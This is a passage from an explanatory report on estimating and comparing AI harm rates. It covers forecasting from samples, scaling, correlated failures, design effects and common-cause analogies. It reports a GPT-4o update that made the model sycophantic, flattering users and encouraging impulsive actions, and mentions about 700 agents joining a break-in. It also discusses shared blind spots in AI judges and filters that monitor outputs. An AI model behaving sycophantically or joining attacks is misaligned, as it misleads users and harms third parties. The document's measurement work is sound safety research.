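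Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for information about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological topics. A model without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 queries on each. The researchers mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because they could calculate it without generating thousands of responses. They drew small test sets, used them to forecast the risk from the worst query in sets of up to 90,000, and compared the forecasts with the true values.

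Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all combinations of test size and deployment size, 72% were that close. The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. For the average to be that high, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of more than 1,000.

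Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is. The method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve (the log-normal) to all the test results instead of only the highest ten. Jones and colleagues note that an unbiased method would be too low half the time, so theirs leans towards overestimating the risk.

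In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers generated many responses to each query and counted those that contained a key term. In some cases, no query in the test set produced the term more than half the time, but one in the larger set did. The method predicted this in 75% of those cases.

For Developer A, the largest remaining problem is how far the forecast must extrapolate. Going from 10,000 test queries to A's billion daily queries is an increase of five orders of magnitude, and the experiments covered at most three. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue, but checking it would require millions or billions of queries. They also assumed that the test and the deployment contain the same kinds of queries, and they warn that real attackers may adapt to the model.

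It is also easy to use the wrong n. Every query in the chemical and biological experiments was an attempt to obtain dangerous information, so the forecast's n should count only such attempts. If only one in 100,000 of A's queries is such an attempt, A receives 10,000 a day and B receives 200.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) extends the idea by training AI agents so that their worst results in deployment are easier to forecast from a small set of tasks. The method randomly splits each set of training tasks into a small group used for the forecast and a large group that stands in for deployment.

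### Sampling the same prompt thousands of times

Measuring elicitation probabilities directly takes many samples. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a prompt that produces an unsafe response once in a million attempts. A tester who generated ten responses to that prompt would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of seeing an unsafe one.

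Angell and colleagues used far more responses. They gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests, without trying to bypass the models' safeguards. For each request, they first collected the response each model produces when it always picks the most likely next word, then sampled 10,000 random responses.

| Model | Requests with a harmful response, single response | Requests with at least one, 10,000 responses |
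|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column gives the share of requests that produced *at least one* harmful response in 10,000 attempts, which is not a harm rate and rises with the number of attempts. For Llama-3.1-8B, that share was 74%, but the share of its responses that were harmful could be anywhere from 0.0074%, if each of those requests produced exactly one harmful response, to 74%, if every response to them was harmful. The number of attempts can also change the ranking. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more of them after about 1,000 responses per request.

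Company reports can also mix up prompts and responses. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts (1.2%) led to at least one response that was more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had generated five responses to each prompt, so between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2%. A deployment total requires the rate per response, because users receive responses.

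Angell and colleagues used *importance sampling* to measure rare failures with fewer responses. They altered a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version of it, collected harmful responses from that version, and weighted each response by how much less likely the original model was to write it. Suppose half of the unsafe version's responses are harmful, and the original model is 10,000 times less likely to write each harmful one. The original's failure probability is then 0.5 ÷ 10,000, or 1 in 20,000. The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth of the responses. It could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses. At that rate, 500 ordinary responses would have only about a 5% chance of including a failure. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

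Small changes in wording greatly changed the chance of a harmful response. For a prompt asking Phi-4 for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance was about one in a million. For the riskiest of 25 rewordings, it was 19%. An accurate estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to the harm rate in a deployment where people ask the same thing in many ways.

Angell and colleagues then used estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst-query risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This was easier than the task Jones and colleagues attempted, because the second set of requests was only 2.3 times as large as the first and a random split puts rewordings of the same request in both. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests that the two lines of work complement each other, since more precise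 probabilities for individual events could improve forecasts for whole deployments.

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, goes directly from repeated sampling to a total, using the formula

expected failures = Q × p

where Q is the number of queries and p is the failure rate measured in the test. This is the expected count again. Broadwater generated 100 responses to each of 90 prompts about safety and security, or 9,000 responses per model, and converted the failure rates into "incidents" per 100,000 queries. These are harmful outputs in the sense used for A and B, and their number depends heavily on what counts as a failure.

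| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B, per 100,000 | GPT-OSS-20B, per 100,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 5,361 | 1,262 | 4.2 |
| Also responses that should have been refusals | 19,504 | 1,715 | 11.4 |
| Also gibberish | 19,504 | 7,821 | 2.5 |

GPT-OSS-20B does better under all three definitions, by a factor of 2.5 to more than 11 depending on the definition. The formula is sound as long as p is measured on the kind of queries that Q counts. Here p was measured on 90 risky prompts, so the rates overstate harm in ordinary traffic, as AILuminate's do. The 9,000 responses provide strong evidence about those 90 prompts but much weaker evidence about differently worded ones.

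Broadwater also found that fewer prompts were free of failures after repeated sampling than after three responses each. That would happen even if the model's failure rate were the same in both tests. A prompt with a 1% failure rate has a 97% chance of producing no failures in three responses, but only a 37% chance in 100.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) introduces RareTrap, a method that looks for rare failures across many prompts without access to a model's weights. It approaches a rare event in stages. Suppose 10% of prompts produce a response of more than 1,000 words, 10% of those produce more than 2,000, and 10% of those more than 4,000. The chance of a response over 4,000 words is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. At each stage, RareTrap generates new prompts similar to those that came closest to the rare event,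 so it needs as few as 200 tests in all.

Eshra and colleagues tested for extremely long and repetitive responses, which waste computing power. Their test for length included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The prompts came from a mathematical procedure for choosing words and word fragments, not from users. The results varied considerably with the version of the procedure, and the researchers say the results are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. The results can show which of two models fails more often on the same artificial prompts, but multiplying them by a developer's traffic would not give a valid incident total.

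### When growth changes the rate

Multiplying a test rate by a larger deployment assumes that growth itself leaves the rate alone. A simple way to check is to write

H = c × E^b

where H is the number of harmful outputs, E is exposure, and c and b are constants. Dividing both sides by E gives the harm rate, c × E^(b − 1). Exposure drops out only if b = 1. If b is above 1, the rate rises as the deployment grows, and if b is below 1, it falls.

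| b | A's harmful outputs at 2 billion queries a day | At 10 billion a day | Rate at 10 billion, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3,480 | 12,600 | 1.26 |
| 1 | 4,000 | 20,000 | 2 |
| 1.2 | 4,590 | 31,700 | 3.17 |

With measurements at two sizes, b is log(H₂/H₁) divided by log(E₂/E₁).

Growth could push b above 1 if new users send a larger share of sensitive queries. Sensitive queries make up 1% of A's current traffic. Suppose A gained a second billion queries a day, 3% of them sensitive, and its rates on each type stayed the same. The first billion would still produce 2,000 harmful outputs, but the second would produce 4,000. The total would triple while exposure doubled, so b would be about 1.58.

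A popular product may also attract more attackers, because a successful attack on it reaches more people or earns more money. Suppose attackers cause 200 of A's 2,000 daily harmful outputs, and those 200 quadruple to 800 when A's traffic doubles, while the rest only double. The total would rise to 4,400, and b would be about 1.14.

Money has the opposite effect, because a larger company can spread the cost of a better filter over more queries. If doubling its traffic let A pay for a filter that stopped a quarter of its harmful outputs, the total would rise from 2,000 to 3,000, and b would be about 0.58.

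These effects can cancel out. If the new users brought A's total to 6,000 and a better filter stopped a third of that, 4,000 would remain, and b would be 1. That would be a coincidence, and b might change when traffic doubled again. Some changes also come from the passage of time rather than traffic growth. Williams and colleagues list new applications, world events, new tools and seasonal habits among the reasons next month's queries may differ from last month's.

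How to interpret the gap between A and B depends on b. If B grew to A's size with b = 1, it would produce 10,000 harmful outputs a day, five times as many as A. If its b were about 0.59, it would produce 2,000, the same as A, and B's higher rate today would be entirely due to its smaller size. We can't tell which is true from the two companies' current figures, because the companies differ in more than size.

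### Evidence on b

No developer seems to have published the figures needed to calculate b for a chatbot. Crashes on Ohio's roads give values of b from 0.49 to 0.70, but these depend on how cars affect one another in traffic. The estimates for chatbot conversations about self-harm, in which exposure tripled and harm grew 1.7-fold, give a b of about 0.46. The rate fell in those estimates because the researchers assumed lower failure shares for newer models, not because of scale.

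OpenAI's reports of child sexual exploitation seem to point the other way. WIRED's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025) found that the company sent 947 reports in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025, a 79-fold increase, while weekly ChatGPT users grew about fourfold. Taken literally, these figures give a b of about 3.2. The number of images and other items in those reports rose only 23-fold, from 3,252 to 74,559, which gives a b of about 2.3.

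Neither figure is a good estimate of b. The reports include illegal material that users upload, so most of them may not concern harmful outputs. OpenAI also says that it may send several reports about the same user or item, and that it sends follow-up reports when it learns more about a serious case. A company that searches more thoroughly, or adds a feature for uploading images, will report more even if its users behave as before.

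OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports for the first half of 2026, 69% more than a year earlier. It gives no usage figure alongside that count. Reports per user could have risen or fallen, depending on whether the number of users grew by less or more than 69%.

A change in the law can have an even larger effect. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives these reports from online platforms in the United States, also collects reports of child sex trafficking. NCMEC's *The work never stops* says platforms sent 8,480 of these in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, and attributes the increase to a new law that expanded what platforms must report. Even if use of the platforms had doubled in those two years, b would be about 3.6, mostly because of the new law.

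To measure b properly, a company would have to keep its model, its definition of a harmful output and its detection method the same while its traffic grew. A launch in a new country would be a better test than releasing the model to a random 1% of existing users and then to all of them, because the company could compare the harm rate before and after the new users joined. In the random release, the first group would ask the same mix of questions as everyone else, so b would come out close to 1 regardless of how new kinds of users would affect the harm rate.

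## What correlated failures change

Even if Developer A's harm rate stays at 2 per million as the company grows, its number of harmful outputs could vary widely from day to day. Failures are *correlated* when they tend to occur together, usually because they share a cause, such as a faulty update that reaches every user at once. Correlation changes how likely a very bad day is and how much we can conclude from a test result, but it doesn't change the average total.

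### The same average, very different months

Suppose 100 hospitals each run an AI system that has a 1% chance of failing in any month. The expected number of failures is 100 × 0.01, or 1 a month, whether or not the systems tend to fail together. Expected counts always add, because correlation between failures doesn't change any hospital's long-run average. Observed counts also add, even if a single fault caused all the failures.

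The *variance* is the average squared distance between the actual count and the expected one. For n systems with the same failure chance p and the same correlation ρ between every pair,

variance = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Each system contributes p(1 − p) by itself, which gives the part before the square brackets. Each system is also paired with each of the n − 1 others, and the correlation within those pairs adds the rest. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) gives the equivalent formula for an average, with the same factor in brackets.

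The correlation ρ is 0 if the systems fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. When failures are rare, ρ is close to the chance that a second system fails in a month when the first one does. If p is 1% and ρ is 0.1, for example, that chance is 10.9%.

| How the failures are related | Expected failures | Variance | Chance of any failure | Chance that all 100 fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
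| Independent | 1 | 0.99 | 63% | Practically zero |
| ρ = 0.1, from a rare fault that hits everyone | 1 | 10.8 | 60% | 0.1% |
| ρ = 0.1, from occasional bad months | 1 | 10.8 | 9% | Practically zero |
| Perfectly correlated | 1 | 99 | 1% | 1% |

If the systems are perfectly correlated, 99 months out of 100 pass without any failure, and in the other month every hospital loses its system. Someone who knew only that each system fails 1% of the time could not distinguish this from single failures spread evenly over the months. If the hospitals took turns, with exactly one system failing each month, the chance of at least one failure in a given month would be 100%.

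The two middle rows have the same correlation but different causes. In one, a shared fault disables all 100 systems about once in 1,000 months, and each system otherwise has a 0.9% chance of failing independently each month. In the other, about one month in 11 is bad, perhaps because a difficult kind of case is more common that month. Each system has a 10.9% chance of failing in a bad month and no chance of failing in other months. The expected number of failures and the variance are the same in both rows, but a month with at least one failure is more than six times as likely in the first.

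Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that the correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all of them fail at once. Chen also measured this on 330 mathematics problems attempted by 67 language models from 21 providers. All 67 models failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Because 17 is a small number, the true share could be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%, but the prediction is below that whole range.

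### Tiny correlations in a large deployment

The formula multiplies ρ by n − 1, so a correlation too small to notice between two queries can account for most of the variation in the total across a billion. If A's harmful outputs were independent, their daily number would have a variance of about 2,000 and a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of about 45. With a correlation of one in a million, the variance would be about 2 million and the standard deviation about 1,400, so days with 600 or 3,400 harmful outputs would not be unusual.

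A correlation of that size can easily arise. A would have one if its harm rate averaged 2 per million but varied daily with a standard deviation of 1.4 per million, for instance because of the news or small changes to the model.

Developer A could check its own records for correlated failures. If failures are independent and traffic is steady, the variance of the daily failure counts should be close to their average. A much larger variance suggests a shared cause, although busy weekdays and quiet weekends could also produce it.

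Correlation between companies also affects the uncertainty of their joint total. Adding A's and B's margins of error overstates that uncertainty if the two fail independently, but is correct if their incident counts are perfectly correlated. The counts for two products built on the same model could be almost perfectly correlated.

### What 10,000 related prompts are worth

Failures are correlated in test results too. Testers often write a few basic prompts and then reword each one many times. If a model handles one version badly, it will probably handle the others badly too, so each extra version adds less information than a new prompt would.

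Statisticians measure the loss with the *design effect*, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Leslie Kish's work on surveys in 1965. For families of m prompts with correlation ρ inside each family,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective sample size = number of prompts / design effect

Suppose a test has 10,000 prompts in 100 families of 100, with a correlation of 0.2 inside each family. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8, so the test estimates the average about as precisely as 480 independent prompts would. Its margin of error is about 4.6 times as wide as it would be with 10,000 independent prompts.

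Writing more versions of the same prompts would barely help. With 1,000 prompts in each family, the total would be 100,000, but the effective sample size would be only 498. Spreading the original total of 10,000 prompts across 1,000 families of 10 would raise the effective sample size to about 3,570.

The reason is that a family is never worth more than 1/ρ independent prompts, which is five here. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found an even lower limit when AI models judged the same answer ten times. On one benchmark, the correlation between repeated judgements ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgements were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Repeatedly running an automatic safety grader on one response is therefore a poor way to find out whether it is harmful.

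*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) brought this correction to language model testing. Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, recommended *clustered standard errors*, a method from the social sciences. The calculation starts with the ordinary margin of error and adjusts it for related questions. For every pair of questions in the same family, it multiplies the two scores' differences from the overall average. Pairs that are both wrong or both right widen the margin. The method does not require assuming that every pair has the same correlation.

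Miller applied the method to Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which has several questions about each passage of text, the corrected standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has the same mathematics questions in many languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

Some later researchers routinely report the correction. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when chatbots name individual people, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation within prompts was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers were equivalent to 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark for industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, with a correlation of about 0.9. The benchmark is equivalent to about 130 independent questions, and the correction raises its margin of error from 1.2 percentage points to 7.5.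 Free software, including *evalci* (2026), can now calculate clustered standard errors from ordinary test results.

Kaur looked at nine public documents about leading AI models and found that none gave the information needed to make this correction.

### Clean results from related prompts

Correlation also makes a test more likely to show no failures by luck. When failures cluster in a few families, the other families fail less often than the overall rate, and a test can more easily miss the bad ones altogether.

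If 10,000 independent prompts produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%. Replacing 10,000 with the effective sample size of 480 would raise the bound to about 0.6%. But Kaur warns that the effective sample size is only an approximation, and recommends modelling the variation between families with a *beta-binomial* distribution. In this model, each family has its own failure rate. For the 100 families of 100 prompts, it gives an upper bound of about 0.22%, seven times the figure for independent prompts.

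About 1,350 independent prompts would give a bound of 0.22%, so the same test is equivalent to 480 independent prompts for one purpose and 1,350 for another. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) found a similar difference in real data, where 1,000 related observations were equivalent to about 217 independent ones for estimating the median of a set of scores and about 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. A developer that reports a single effective sample size should therefore state which calculation it is for.

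### One update, many users

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and finished the next day. The update made the model *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI had recognised the problem and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

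ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to an earlier OpenAI post preserved by Longterm Wiki. OpenAI hasn't published how many of them received a sycophantic answer. But everyone who used the new version got the same change in the same few days, so the bad answers they received were not independent.

The change came from a combination of adjustments. Several of them, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

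OpenAI's tests did not stop the release because none of them tracked sycophancy, and a larger sample would not have fixed that. Before the release, a small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Testing ten times as many users would have given a more precise measure of how much people liked it. A few expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the ratings were good.

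Failures that share a cause can also be repaired together. One change to the instructions reduced the problem for everybody within days. If the same number of bad answers had come from thousands of unrelated faults, there would have been no single change to reverse.

In this case, correlation doesn't change the expected count calculated before the release. Nobody knows yet whether the update is faulty, and each user's chance of a bad answer already includes that possibility. Once a faulty update is running, the harm rate is higher, and a forecast based on last month's rate will be too low.

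### Different models, same mistakes

Using models from several companies would solve the problem if the models failed on different questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this with multiple-choice results for more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choice.

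Models agreed more often on their mistakes when they came from the same company or shared an underlying design. More accurate models also agreed more often on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. According to Kim and colleagues, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reached the same conclusion with a different measure of similarity.

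These percentages can't be used as ρ in the variance formula, because they measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both fail, while ρ depends on how often both fail. Some of the agreement may also come from errors in the tests. If the official answer to a question is wrong, good models will give the same correct answer and be marked wrong.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how often models fail on the same items. Nine models from seven developers classified how pairs of sentences were related, and Kohli compared each answer with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to only about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. The models' majority vote was right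 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single model at 71.8%.

Correlated failures matter for harm rates because AI models often decide which outputs count as harmful. If the models on a judging panel share a blind spot, they will all miss the same harmful outputs, and their agreement will make the resulting rate look more reliable than it is.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two checkers. If they miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the bad cases, with correlation ρ, the share that both miss is

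p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose A screens its answers with two filters. One misses 10% of harmful outputs and the other misses 5%. If the filters fail independently, 0.5% of harmful outputs get past both. If the weaker filter also misses everything the better one misses, 5% get past both, so adding the weaker filter achieves nothing.

Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge whether simple claims were true. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. The same reduction would lower the share that both of A's filters miss from about 2.9% to 2.2%, still more than four times what it would be if the filters failed independently. The effect in the experiment was smaller and less consistent. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8%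 to 8.9% with that method but rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. A more accurate filter may therefore be a better choice than one from a different company.

### The monoculture debate

Economists and computer scientists call widespread reliance on one system *algorithmic monoculture*, by analogy with planting a single crop. The standard reference is Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). According to the summary in *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice for each decision-maker, but its correlated failures can leave everyone worse off than if they had relied on less accurate but independent judgements. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) raises a similar concern about general-purpose AI, where a few models now support applications in healthcare, finance and education. It adds that models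 built separately may still share weaknesses.

Hiring is the usual example. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.75^20, or 0.3%. The average applicant got five interviews in both cases, because each of the 20 firms interviewed a quarter of them.

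Some of that 20% is appropriate, since firms filling the same job should agree about people who can't do it. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) go further and doubt that monoculture raises the risk of shutting people out of every opportunity. They also argue that the comparison with crops is too hasty to settle the question. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper, so the two sides of this debate overlap. The effect on the spread of outcomes follows from arithmetic, but whether that spread is unjust depends on how many rejections were mistakes.

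### Common-cause failure in nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers have had to estimate for decades how often a shared cause will make several parts fail together. A plant may have two pumps for the same job so that one can take over if the other breaks. If each pump fails once in 1,000 attempts and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million attempts. But a single maintenance error, flood or design flaw could disable both.

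The simplest way to allow for this is the *beta-factor model*, which assigns a share β of each pump's failures to causes that disable every pump at once and treats the rest as independent. With β = 0.1, the shared causes alone disable both pumps once in 10,000 attempts, about 100 times as often as if all failures were independent. When failures are rare, β is nearly the same as ρ. The row for a rare fault that hits all 100 hospitals is a beta-factor model with β of about 0.1.

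In *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), Bao, Zhang and colleagues estimated β, the share of a unit's failures that also affect its duplicate, for digital control systems. Their estimates were 0.123 for hardware and 0.568 for identical software. If one unit fails once in 1,000 attempts, two units would both fail about once in 8,100 attempts from hardware faults, but once in 1,760 from software faults. A second copy of the software would prevent less than half of the failures, because it contains the same errors as the first.

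The *alpha-factor model*, which US regulators use, is more detailed because it records how many components failed in each event. If 95 of 100 failure events in a group of three pumps disabled one pump, 3 disabled two and 2 disabled all three, the alpha factors would be 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02. A single β would not distinguish the events that disabled two pumps from those that disabled all three.

*Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the US estimates these shares from a national database and updates them every five years. Common-cause events in the database fell from 164 in 1997–2001 to 13 in 2017–2020. This decline is good for the plants but leaves less data for estimating the shares. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) notes that engineers usually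 know a component's overall failure rate well but the share due to common causes poorly.

An AI developer is likely to be in the same position. Developer A has 2,000 harmful outputs a day from which to estimate its harm rate, but perhaps only a few events a year in which one fault affects many products or customers. It could follow the nuclear database's example by recording, for every fault it finds, how many of its products and customers the fault affected.

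The comparison is limited because hospitals using the same AI system are not backups for one another. A plant with two redundant pumps loses their function only if both fail, but if the AI system fails at a hundred hospitals, each failure harms somebody. Ma and colleagues also distinguish redundant copies failing together from one digital system disabling several machines, and they recommend modelling the second kind of dependence explicitly. If 100 products send their queries to one company's model, an analyst should likewise include that model as a single component whose failure stops all 100, instead of estimating a correlation between the products' failures.

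### When harm is not proportional to the count

Correlation describes how failures are grouped. Whether it makes things worse depends on how much damage a group of failures does.

If a failure at one of the 100 hospitals does the same damage regardless of how many others fail, the expected harm is the same in all four rows of the first table. For example, 100 failures in one month would then do as much total damage as one failure a month for 100 months.

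Simultaneous failures can do more damage than the same number spread out. One hospital that loses its system can send patients to its neighbours, which is impossible if the neighbours have lost theirs. A faulty chatbot update could likewise send more people to crisis helplines in one weekend than their staff could answer. A simple way to represent this is to let the cost of k failures in a month be k². Two failures then cost 4 and ten cost 100. The average of a squared count is its variance plus the square of its expected value, so

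expected cost = variance + (expected failures)²

The expected number of failures is always 1 here, which means that any increase in variance goes straight into the cost.

Later failures can also do less damage than the first. Suppose all 100 systems hold the same confidential file and can fail by leaking it. The first leak does nearly all the harm. If the harm is scored as 1 when any system leaks the file and 0 otherwise, the expected harm equals the probability of at least one leak.

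| How the failures are related | Expected failures | Expected cost if failures overload responders (k²) | Expected cost if only the first leak matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 1.99 | 0.63 |
| ρ = 0.1, rare fault that hits everyone | 1 | 11.8 | 0.60 |
| ρ = 0.1, occasional bad months | 1 | 11.8 | 0.09 |
| Perfectly correlated | 1 | 100 | 0.01 |

Compared with independent failures, perfectly correlated failures raise the expected harm about fiftyfold when they overload the responders, and cut it by more than 98% when only the first leak does harm.

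The fiftyfold increase depends on the choice of k², which makes 100 simultaneous failures 10,000 times as bad as one. Suppose instead that responders can handle ten failures a month, each doing 1 unit of damage, and that every further failure does 3. All 100 failing together would do 10 + 270 = 280 units of damage, so a 1% chance of that gives an expected damage of 2.8. If the failures were independent, the expected damage would be almost exactly 1. Correlation raises expected damage whenever damage rises faster than the number of failures, but nobody can calculate how much without knowing how the damage grows.

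When harm grows faster than the number of failures, failures that happen together do more harm than the same failures would separately. Suppose k failures in the same month cause k² units of harm. Then 50 failures in the north cause 2,500 units if they happen alone, and so do 50 in the south. If both happen in the same month, they cause 10,000 units, so adding the two regions' separate estimates would miss half the harm.

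Simultaneous mistakes could be especially costly in financial markets, because a price normally averages out many traders' errors. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) simulated markets in which trading agents based on language models received misleading information. Prices strayed five to seven times as far as in markets with only random noise, because the agents made the same errors at the same time. The paper argues that adding models from more providers would not remove the main cause. All of its evidence comes from simulations, so the size of the effect in real markets is unknown.

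### Many claims from one fault

Insurers use the term *accumulation risk* for the danger that a single event will produce many claims. Suppose an insurer covers the 100 hospitals and pays $1 million for each failure. It expects to pay an average of $1 million a month. If failures are independent, a $5 million reserve is enough in 99.95% of months. If they are perfectly correlated, the insurer pays nothing in 99% of months and owes $100 million in the other 1%.

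Insurers normally deal with uncertainty by covering more customers, since good and bad luck tend to cancel out. This works much less well when customers' losses share a cause.

| Customers | Expected failures a month | Standard deviation as a share of expected failures, independent | The same share with ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | about 100% | about 330% |
| 10,000 | 100 | about 10% | about 315% |

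If failures are independent, having a hundred times as many customers makes the insurer's monthly bill ten times as predictable, but with a correlation of 0.1 it makes almost no difference. However many policies the insurer sells, the standard deviation of the bill can't fall below √(ρ(1 − p)/p) times the expected bill, which is about 315% of it here.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes the same limit for groups of AI agents. Faults stay local and average out as the group grows if each agent runs its own model, but when all the agents share one model, a fault reaches every agent and adding more doesn't reduce the risk. The paper uses illustrative numbers rather than data from real deployments, but the conclusion follows from the variance formula.

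About 700 agents joined the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which shows how many failures can follow from one situation. An insurer could protect itself by capping its total payout for any one fault, or the number of its customers who depend on the same model. It would need to know which model each customer uses, including those whose software suppliers rely on A or B. Even accurate failure rates for each customer don't include that information.

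## Which figures support which comparison between developers

An insurer needs several figures about each AI system it covers. Most public comparisons of developers use only one, either a harm rate or an incident total, to conclude which company is safer. Each such conclusion depends on several premises that people rarely state.

### "A lower harm rate means a safer developer"

A produces 2 harmful outputs per million queries and B produces 10, but in the earlier example A's rate per user-week was twice B's because A's users sent more queries. One can argue that the rate per query is fairer, since the number of queries a person sends isn't a property of the system. That argument is convincing for single questions, but weaker for harm that builds up over a long conversation in which no single answer breaks a safety standard.

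The argument also assumes that both companies define and detect harmful outputs in the same way. But a difference in detection would make B's true rate lower than A's only if B found more than five times as large a share of its harmful outputs as A did.

The difference between the rates must also come from the systems, not from what their users ask. This isn't true of A and B, whose ranking by crude rate comes entirely from their traffic mix. B's choice of market is a reason to hold it responsible for the harm, but it doesn't make B's model worse than A's at answering any kind of question.

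Finally, the argument depends on the premise that a developer is safer if its system does less harm per use. This counts every harmful output as equally bad. If one of A's 2,000 daily failures gave working instructions for a weapon while all of B's were insults, few people would call A the safer developer. A separate rate for each level of severity would help, although the worst failures are the rarest and so the hardest to measure. Even perfect rates would leave out how much people use each system, so if the other premises held, the argument would show that A is safer to use but not that it does less harm in total.

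### "More incidents mean a worse developer"

A database that groups repeated failures can list fewer incidents for the company that harms more people. If one fault at company B harms 1,000 people in the same way, and five unrelated faults at company A harm one person each, the database lists one incident for B and five for A. This happens even when the same rule applies to both companies, because the rule counts a repeated failure only once. Recording the number of people harmed beside each entry would solve this problem.

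Comparing listed incidents is also misleading if one company's failures are more likely than another's to become public. The best remedy is to compare only events that are hard to hide, such as deaths, or to measure how many events go unreported. Aviation researchers have measured underreporting. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite an estimate that the US aviation regulator's systems capture 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft. On that estimate, 910 reports would mean about 1,000 collisions. Nobody seems to have a comparable figure for AI incidents.

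Comparing developers by incident totals also assumes that they are responsible for the incidents listed under their names. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists an espionage campaign among Anthropic's major safety incidents. By Anthropic's account, a Chinese state-sponsored group used its coding tool to try to break into about thirty targets. The spies bear most of the blame, but Anthropic built the tool and might have been able to make it harder to misuse, so it may share some responsibility. Anthropic also detected and disclosed the campaign, and a company that hadn't investigated similar misuse might have no such entry in the index.

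The last premise, that a developer responsible for more harm is worse than one responsible for less, ignores how much each developer's systems are used. A hospital that treats fifty times as many patients as another will usually have more deaths without being worse. But answering a billion other queries well doesn't help the people A harms, and a larger company can usually afford better safeguards, so A's total is a fair measure of the harm it is accountable for. Whether people would be safer without A depends on what its users would do instead.

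### Matching the figure to the question

| Question | Most useful figure |
|---|---|
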